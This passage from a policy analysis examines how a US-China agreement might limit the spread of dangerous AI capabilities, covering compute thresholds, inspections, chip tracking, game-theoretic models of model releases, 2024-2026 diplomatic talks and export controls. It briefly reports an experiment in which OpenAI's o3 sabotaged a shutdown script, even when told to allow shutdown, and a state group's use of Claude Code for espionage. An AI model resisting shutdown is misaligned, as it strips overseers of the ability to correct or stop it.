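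Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. But researchers can work out many new methods on fewer than eight H100s, and he considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Researchers need more chips to test an idea at full scale, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the work. They could review the code of every large run on registered chips and look for unfamiliar methods. If AI systems take over most of this research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

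### How long 16 chips would take

Scher and colleagues calculate how long the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered, 16 H100s, would need to reach the treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and achieve half of their theoretical maximum. Each chip then sustains about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time is

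10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. At the slower speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ it would be about five. Few people would wait that long for a model weaker than those they can already download, so at first the two limits fit together fairly well.

The treaty sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. The same 16 chips would reach it in 73 days. This limit is more relevant to someone who wants to make a downloaded model more dangerous, and it offers much less protection.

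Better algorithms weaken both limits. If their efficiency triples each year, the rate assumed earlier and also used by Scher and colleagues, someone who started after *t* years would need 2/3ᵗ years to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

| Start of training | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
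| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| After 4 years | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Someone who waited a year for better methods would finish four months before someone who started immediately. After about 4.2 years, the run would need only 10²² FLOP, the level below which the treaty allows runs without a report or approval.

The treaty's technical staff could lower the limits, but halving the cluster size to eight H100s would only double the training time, and inspectors already have little hope of finding a cluster of 16. This is why MIRI also wants to ban research. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid only training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 16 chips 2,000 years. A limit that high is much easier to enforce, but it would allow models stronger than any that exist today.

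### What inspectors learn

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may reveal secrets that an opponent could use. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

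In simplified form, let *m* be the amount of access that inspectors have. They catch a cheat with probability p(m). If cheating brings a gain G and getting caught brings a loss L, the threat of inspection deters cheating when

p(m) × L > G.

Inspections also expose secrets worth S(m) to the inspected state. It will sign only if S(m) is smaller than B, its benefit from the agreement. Both p and S rise with access, so an agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to meet the first condition and low enough to meet the second.

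Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body's staff could inspect all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP before it began. They would be supervised and could not take any files away, but they could remember a good training method. The treaty would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which would protect secrets but also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

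Negotiators have faced this problem before. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a compromise that let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant, but not enter the plant. Traffic recorders and FlexHEG are meant to do the same for data centres, by letting inspectors learn whether the operator has broken a rule and as little else as possible. If they worked, they would raise p without raising S by nearly as much.

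### Which promises others could check

The difficulty of checking an obligation depends on how much hardware a violation needs and whether it leaves traces outside the building.

| Obligation | How hard it is to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the largest data centres | Easy | Satellites and public records reveal most of them |
| Keep chips in agreed places | Fairly easy | Running chips can answer location checks, but chips in transit cannot |
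| No training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Moderate | A 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips, which a state might still conceal |
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Hard | A 90-day run needs about 320 chips, enough for a few containers |
| Guard weights to a set standard | Moderate | Inspectors can test the precautions, but cannot prove that nobody has taken a copy |
| No unauthorised distillation | Hard | The requests resemble those of ordinary customers |
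| No forbidden research | Nearly impossible on a small scale | A few people and eight chips may be enough |
| No publication of dangerous weights | Easy to notice, impossible to reverse | Anyone can see the release, but nobody can recall the copies |

For most obligations, catching a violation early limits the damage. Inspectors can stop a training run halfway or return diverted chips to the register. But once a developer has published a model's weights, inspectors can at most identify the developer for punishment. A government might order everyone to delete their copies of the weights, but no inspector could confirm that everyone had complied.

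Checks on publication have to come before a model is released. A developer could submit each model for tests agreed by both sides, and inspectors could confirm that it later published the same model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that the testers never see the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Current chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a state.

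### Using export checks for a treaty

The United States wants location checks to keep chips out of China, but a treaty could use the same measurements. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement would be a useful trial of the methods an international agreement might need. Only the list of permitted places would have to change. A chip passes an export check if it is in a country where the buyer may have it, and would pass a treaty check if it were in a registered data centre, including one in China.

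China has little reason to trust the present system. An American company makes the chips, installs their keys and runs the servers, and an American agency decides what happens to a chip that fails a check. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for chip tracking. From China's perspective, a function that can report a chip's location to Washington might also be able to switch the chip off.

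Several changes could reduce that suspicion. Each side could run its own landmark servers, so that neither relied on the other's measurements. Both could examine the software and watch the factory install the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could measure its own distance from a server and reveal only that it was inside a permitted area, which would keep the exact locations of sensitive data centres secret. The results could go to a joint body, under rules set in advance for responding to a failed check.

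The two countries would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design it together and justify each design choice to each other, or that each contribute its own guarantee processor to every device. If the processors gave different results, the device would lock. Neither side could then cheat through a backdoor in its own processor, although either might be able to shut the device down.

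The checks would also have to apply to both the United States and China. Nvidia's software now covers foreign cloud companies, but a treaty would have to cover data centres in Texas too, and Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. American companies would have to let a body that included Chinese officials confirm where their chips were.

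## Whether the United States and China could agree while competing

Chinese inspectors will not enter data centres in Texas, nor American ones data centres in Guizhou, unless both governments expect an agreement to leave them better off. The argument that it could, even while they compete, has four premises:

- Both countries suffer when dangerous capabilities reach third parties.
- Together they control most of the supply.
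- They can agree on which capabilities are dangerous.
- Limits on spread need not change the balance of power between them.

The narrowest agreement that fits these premises would require each country to stop its developers from publishing the weights of any model above an agreed danger threshold. Both countries could still build such models, use them and sell supervised access to them.

Michaela Dodge, of the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, oppose any such treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They want the United States to unilaterally deny AI technology to China and its allies while developing its own AI as fast as possible. They acknowledge in a footnote that the AI model Claude largely wrote their survey of the current state of AI,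 using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

### Harm from third parties

A criminal with a capable open-weight model can attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York, and an engineered pathogen could infect people in both countries. China has acknowledged such dangers. Its national framework for AI safety, first issued in 2024, warned that AI could help people without expertise to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its account of the September 2026 summit in Washington proposes that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

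A system that escaped its owner's control could also harm both countries. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade Research on o3, an OpenAI model. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven of 100 runs. The tests were contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the most advanced capabilities is "incredibly important". They accept much of the case for limiting that spread and mainly dispute that a treaty could help.

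Governments also have their own uses for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that states that can use AI this way would want meaningful regulation. The campaign suggests that China wants cyber capabilities for itself, but China could still want to keep them from criminals. If these capabilities spread to criminals, that can even hurt a state's own hackers, because victims repair the flaws that criminals exploit.

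The harm may be unequal, however. If Chinese officials expect most AI-assisted attacks to hit American companies, they will give up little to prevent them. Lonergan also notes that China judges the security risks of AI partly by the danger to the regime and the Communist Party, so Chinese officials may worry less about ransomware than about a model that helps dissidents. The two countries' interests are closest on biological weapons, since neither could count on an epidemic staying abroad.

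### Control of the supply

Chan estimates that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the world's top models. The two countries have also received about 82 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. A publication rule that both enforced would therefore cover nearly every developer likely to reach a new dangerous capability first.

Both governments could probably impose such a rule on their companies. In June 2026 a letter from the US commerce secretary was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models from all its customers. Chinese developers must register their chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, which gives officials a good deal of influence over the developers.

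The United States and China will not control the supply of any one capability for long. McBride and Thierer point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that the cost of training a leading system keeps many countries out today, but that this is changing rapidly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁵ in about two years. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $14 million of rented computing, which companies in France or the Gulf could easily afford. The United States and China would have to bring such countries into the agreement within a few years, although the two would probably still reach the next dangerous capability first.

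Dodge and Hochberg think the United States can manage without China, because it and its allies control the important inputs, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. They cite estimates that put the "half-life" of this advantage at five to ten years. But controlling chips doesn't let Washington stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

Dodge and Hochberg also describe serious gaps in the current export controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg present these gaps as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but they count just as much against the export restrictions the pair recommend instead.

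### Agreement on what is dangerous

McBride and Thierer doubt that rivals could ever agree on a definition of safe AI. They argue that people within most countries disagree about what values a model should have, so countries with different political systems are even less likely to agree. They add that China refused to sign even a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI. This is a good objection to a treaty that would make AI systems fair or well behaved, but a rule about publishing models would require much less agreement. The United States and China could agree, for example, that nobody should publish a model that can guide a novice to a working pathogen, and settle on a test for that ability. Both countries have renounced biological weapons, so neither would lose a military option that it admits to wanting.

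Dodge and Hochberg raise a different problem. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email campaign and help design a protein on the same day, and inspectors would see no change in what its owner possesses. This would defeat most rules about how a state uses its models. It matters less for a publication rule, because testers measure what a model can do before anyone downloads it, whatever its owner intends.

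McBride and Thierer expect companies and governments to refuse the access that such tests require. When they wrote in January 2025, companies had already turned down requests from the first AI safety institutes. Several American developers have since given their own government early access. Neither the United States nor China has given the other such access, but a publication rule would require it only for models whose weights a developer was about to publish. The developer would have few secrets left to protect in those weights, although the test questions could still reveal what the testers know about weapons.

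The two governments would find it much harder to agree on cyberattacks, which both carry out. A threshold strict enough to hinder criminals might also soon cover every leading open-weight model.

The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as a way for Beijing to set the rules while presenting this as multilateral cooperation. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry still stresses the central role of the United Nations but is willing to keep talking to the United States directly. A short bilateral list of capabilities that neither side will publish would at least postpone the argument over institutions.

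### The balance of power

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted reactor sales to other countries without limiting their own arsenals. A publication rule could work the same way. The United States would keep its lead in computing power and closed models, and China could continue training models for its own economy and armed forces.

But publishing models is one of the main ways Chinese companies compete. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, reportedly after spending less than $6 million on training, although that figure left out its earlier research. Dodge and Hochberg write that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and even Nvidia offered R1 to their customers within weeks, and that Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. They accuse China of releasing such models in a way that damages the economics of the leading American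 companies.

That intention is hard to prove. A company with few chips has a commercial reason to publish, because its users can then run the model on their own hardware. Whatever the motive, a rule restricting publication would burden Chinese companies more than their American rivals, most of which sell access to closed models. A high threshold would reduce that burden by exempting most open-weight models.

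Dodge and Hochberg expect an agreement to favour China. They think Beijing wants arms control because it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about but lacked the will to punish, and the poor Soviet and Russian record on arms control. McBride and Thierer warn that rivals would use any limit on American AI to catch up or race ahead.

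These are serious objections to limits on development, which a state could break in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. They are weaker against a rule against publishing model weights. A party that keeps the rule gives up no research, and everyone can see when a Chinese or American company breaks it. A government could still leak the weights anonymously, but that would win its companies few customers.

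Dodge and Hochberg also warn that cooperation can spread the technology it is supposed to control. Some of the equipment and trained staff that countries received through Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up in weapons programmes. Agreements that offer chips or model access in return for accepting safety rules carry this risk, but a promise not to publish avoids it because no technology is transferred.

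American officials often argue that China would not pause its AI development if the United States did. Vice President JD Vance raised this worry in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, and feared that Americans would come to depend on Chinese AI. Beijing's latest five-year plan gives the argument some support, since Lonergan describes AI as central to it. But nobody has tested the claim, because Washington has not offered to pause. President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September 2026 because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A publication rule would not require either country to pause.

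Racing ahead, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, would not stop the spread either. They concede that Anthropic only delayed others in getting the same offensive capability when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

### A two-player example

Suppose each government decides whether to let its developers release a dangerous model. If neither allows it, both score 0. Any release does 3 units of harm to each country, because criminals everywhere can download the model. If only one country releases a model, it gains *g* in market share and the other loses 2. If both do, their market shares don't change. The American score comes first in each cell.

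| | China withholds | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, *g* − 3 |
| **United States releases** | *g* − 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

With *g* = 2, a country that releases alone scores −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both withhold, so each country prefers to withhold if it is sure the other will. If it expects the other to release, it does better to release too, because −3 is better than −5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both players want the same outcome but mistrust can keep them from reaching it.

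The trust they need can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability, in one country's judgement, that the other will withhold. Withholding then scores −5(1 − *p*) on average, and releasing scores *p*(*g* − 3) − 3(1 − *p*). Withholding is better when

*p* > 2 / (5 − *g*).

With *g* = 2, each country must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. Regular talks, shared test results and warnings about coming releases might produce that much confidence without the threat of punishment.

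With *g* = 4, a lone releaser scores 1, so each country prefers to release whatever the other does. Both end up with −3 when they could have had 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance is no longer enough, because a country certain that the other would hold back would still gain by releasing. The agreement would need enforcement, such as a trade penalty of more than 1 unit on the first country to release. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *g* exceeds 3, the point at which the gain in market share equals the harm.

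Each country could also enforce the rule by threatening to publish its own models. Suppose the countries face the same choice with each generation of models, and that once one country releases a model, both release theirs in every later round. With *g* = 4, the first country to release scores 1 in that round and −3 in each later one. It does better to withhold if it values each round more than a quarter as much as the one before. However, carrying out the threat would spread dangerous capabilities further, so a trade penalty would be safer.

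The United States and China each have more reason to release a model if a third country might publish an equivalent one anyway. If the probability that it will is *q*, a release by either adds only 3(1 − *q*) to the expected harm. With *g* = 2, each is tempted once *q* exceeds one-third, even if it trusts the other completely. The harm may also differ between the two countries. If China expected to suffer only 1 unit, a gain of 2 would tempt China but not the United States.

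Companies are more easily tempted than governments to publish a model, because they collect most of the gain while the whole population bears the harm. The two governments might therefore be in an assurance game while their companies behave as if *g* were 4. Each government would then have to restrain its own companies as well as trust the other government.

Nobody can measure *g*, but it probably differs between dangers. Few customers want help with pathogens, so the gain from publishing a model that offers it is small, and assurance might be enough. Models that are good at programming are also good at finding software flaws, and programming is a large part of what customers want, so limits on cyber capabilities probably need enforcement.

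### Talks from 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only their own armed forces and did not limit the spread of dangerous capabilities to anyone else.

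The Trump administration at first showed little interest in safety talks. In February 2025 Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In July the two governments published rival plans within days of each other, an American one for winning the AI race and a Chinese one for governing AI globally.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts. The summit is unlikely to have committed either side to anything on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and claims that the two leaders also signed an AI safety pact are hard to reconcile with later reporting. In September, 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, relayed a Reuters report that the two countries were preparing the first formal bilateral talks on AI of Trump's second term.

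### The September dialogue and incident channel

The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan recounts that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry later announced that the latest round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

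Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but refers to AI throughout, though the White House maintained that both sides had adopted Trump's term. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

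CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Lonergan classes the AI arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. They include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain AI development in either country. In the two-player example, they could raise *p* but would not change *g*.

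The incident channel could help limit the spread of dangerous capabilities if governments used it to report stolen weights, or a model that had failed a safety test shortly before publication. The other country would then have some time to repair its systems. But neither government has promised to report such events. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

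Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Testing models before release comes closer to limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities than anything else the two countries have discussed. But a government can share its testing methods without promising to withhold a model that fails. The plan may also be mainly American. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list it.

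The same article, published on 17 November, found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter rules on chips and rented computing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he told an audience that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The guardrails might one day include a rule on publishing dangerous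 models, but until the governments define them, neither can accuse the other of breaking them.

Bessent pointed to the presidents' understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Like the nuclear pledge of 2024, the understanding concerns how the two armed forces use AI and does not limit who else obtains dangerous capabilities. Bessent relied on competition to address their spread. According to AsiaOne, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead may help defenders find flaws first, but attackers would still have those models.

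It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, declined to give a date for the first meeting and referred the question to the responsible department. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November, and by early December neither appears to have confirmed that a separate session took place. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange.

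| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Commitment on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A Board of Trade | None known |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | None, though China's account mentions preventing misuse together |
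| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | None until they define the guardrails |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. To limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, the two governments could first agree to report two things through the incident channel: any theft of a leading model's weights, and any planned release of a model that has failed an agreed test of whether it can help with biological weapons. Neither would have to admit inspectors or slow its own research. A government might conceal a theft to avoid embarrassment, but it could not hide a public release, so the other government would soon know whether it had reported the release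 as promised.

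## Whether competitive export restrictions help or hinder a safety agreement

The United States published its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails". Restrictions might help such talks by buying time, by giving American officials something to trade, or by creating lists, licences and tracking systems that an agreement could use. They might also hinder talks by convincing China that talk of safety is a form of containment, or by pushing it to make its own chips until it no longer needs American ones.

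### Amodei's plan and China's reply

Amodei calls for both restrictions and cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to catch up. He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

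In Amodei's view, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his reasoning that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would "pull ahead", run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps gain military dominance over democracies. To protect the lead, Amodei asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad.

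China's foreign ministry replied two days later. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, wanted all parties to work together and warned that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. According to Stan, the commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", although Amodei does not speak for the US government. Stan also quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, who objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic's commercial interest in the restrictions does not settle whether they would work.

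### Buying time

The argument that export restrictions buy time for a safety agreement assumes that they lengthen the American lead, that American developers would use a longer lead to slow down, and that governments would use the delay to negotiate. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", which suggests that chip restrictions target its main weakness. A commentary in Lawfare calls the same restrictions "a cautionary tale, not a template", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. Both could be right, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions.

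The time that a lead can buy is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal pace, while the rival continues at full pace. The rival draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In that time the leader makes progress that would normally have taken *sL*/(1 − *s*) months, so the total delay is

*L*/(1 − *s*) − *sL*/(1 − *s*) = *L*.

A leader that slows down alone gains a delay equal to its lead, however gradually it uses the lead up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but if the lead is about six months, as the comparisons of released models suggest, the leader would gain only six months. Export restrictions that doubled the lead would double the delay.

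An agreement could achieve the same delay. If the rival also slows, to a fraction *r* of its normal pace, the delay becomes *L*(1 − *s*)/(*r* − *s*). With a six-month lead, an American slowdown to half pace and a Chinese one to three-quarters, the delay is 12 months. A restriction that added six months to the lead but prevented that agreement would also give 12 months, so the United States would gain nothing. If both countries slowed to half pace, the delay could continue indefinitely without China catching up.

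Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would therefore reverse Amodei's order. The United States would first pause AI research, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would try to slow China down only if the talks failed. If China kept going during the pause, the American lead would shrink by a month for each month the pause lasted.

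The weakest assumption is that governments would use the time. Four years after the first chip controls, the United States and China have agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and undefined guardrails. A lead may even make a country less willing to negotiate. Castillo and Chan report that on 13 September Trump played down calls for a slowdown because the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins".

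### Trading chips for safety

Export restrictions could also give the United States something to concede in negotiations. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of slowing China's AI development to win a deal that binds both countries. This can work only if China wants American chips, the United States is willing to allow their sale, and China cannot make an equally painful threat in return.

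Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's chips. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) cites an American indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers. The Chinese government, which would have to sign the agreement, is less keen. According to AI Central, customs officers received instructions in January 2026 to block imports of the H200, which Washington had just cleared for sale. It will be hard to get safety commitments from Beijing by offering a chip that it turns away, though it might value newer chips more.

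The United States has been willing to trade access to chips, but in exchange for concessions unrelated to AI safety. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reports that when Trump approved the H200, the government asked for a 25 percent cut of the sales. Many supporters of the restrictions would not trade them at all. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared supplying China to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", in testimony quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). If opponents of any sale control the decision, American negotiators cannot offer chips in return for safety commitments.

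China can also retaliate. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China restricted several rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, after Trump's April 2025 tariffs. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chip, China stopped rare-earth exports to all countries. Negotiators may therefore end up bargaining over chips and minerals before they discuss AI safety.

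Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware controls will remain very effective. Smugglers evade them, better algorithms reduce the computing power that a model needs, and economic gains now depend on how widely people use AI as well as on who has the best model. The article is about slowing China's progress, so it does not show that access to chips is useless as leverage in safety talks. But if its reasons are sound, Beijing will concede less for that access each year, and Washington should trade it early or not count on it.

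China would probably still make a small concession in exchange for chips. It would give up little by promising not to publish models that help novices make pathogens, so a modest supply of chips might be a fair exchange. It would give up far more by agreeing to a general slowdown.

### Reusing lists, licences and chip tracking

An agreement on chips would need precise definitions of the hardware, officials who can approve or refuse a transfer, and a way to find missing chips. Export agencies already provide the first two and are developing the third. China has such agencies too. According to CSIS, China's 2020 Export Control Law borrows heavily from the American system and includes lists of controlled items and restricted organisations. The American and Chinese governments could compare chip definitions without first creating new agencies.

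Park (2026) notes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that chip design, manufacturing and equipment are spread across several countries, so American controls depend on those countries applying similar ones. If officials in Tokyo, The Hague and Seoul learn to apply a common chip list, they could later apply common safety conditions.

The existing systems mostly record who owns a chip and where it is. They don't show whether a laboratory guards its weights, or whether a model about to go online is dangerous. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verifying promises about either as still "nascent". Amodei's evaluators would fill more of this gap than any export licence could, because they could examine a company's safety work directly. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside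 banks.

Chip tracking is therefore much more useful for an agreement that limits training than for one that limits publication. China also distrusts tracking designed to enforce American restrictions, so the two countries would probably have to rebuild part of the system together. The United States could have started a tracking programme for safety reasons alone, but competition with China has probably made it easier to find money and votes for one.

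### Safety talk as containment

Events in 2026 give a rough test of whether restrictions make China suspicious of safety proposals. According to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading companies called for a slowdown in June and July. Mainstream Chinese media covered some of these calls, but they prompted no official statement. Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with chip controls and harsh language about the Communist Party, drew official condemnation within days.

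But the two cases differ in other ways. The September essay was more prominent, and it appeared 12 days before Xi's visit to Washington. Amodei had already asked for a chip ban in July, according to Forkast. Chinese officials also have a reason to describe chip controls as containment, whatever they privately believe about the motive, because the complaint may help get the controls lifted.

Amodei's choice of words may have done some of the harm. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Straits Times, criticizes "grave danger" and "militarily existential" as poor ways to invite negotiation. It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study did not cover leaders, who often negotiate with people they dislike. Zhuang expects the Communist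 Party to respond to an attack on itself before it considers any policy that comes with it. Politer language might therefore help, but it would not remove Xiang's objection to the restrictions themselves.

Chinese opinion is also more varied than the official replies suggest. Zhuang finds that much of the technology and policy community is sceptical about slowing down but does not reject it, and doubts either Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility. Some influential specialists are privately interested in the idea. Three days after the essay, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, ABC News reports. Leicht and Singer think China's position may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

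Xi agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel less than two weeks after the harsh replies, so suspicion of containment is evidently not enough to prevent talks. It may matter more once an agreement requires China to admit inspectors or hold back a valuable model, because China would then have to believe that the United States wanted safety rather than Chinese secrets.

### Pushing China to make its own chips

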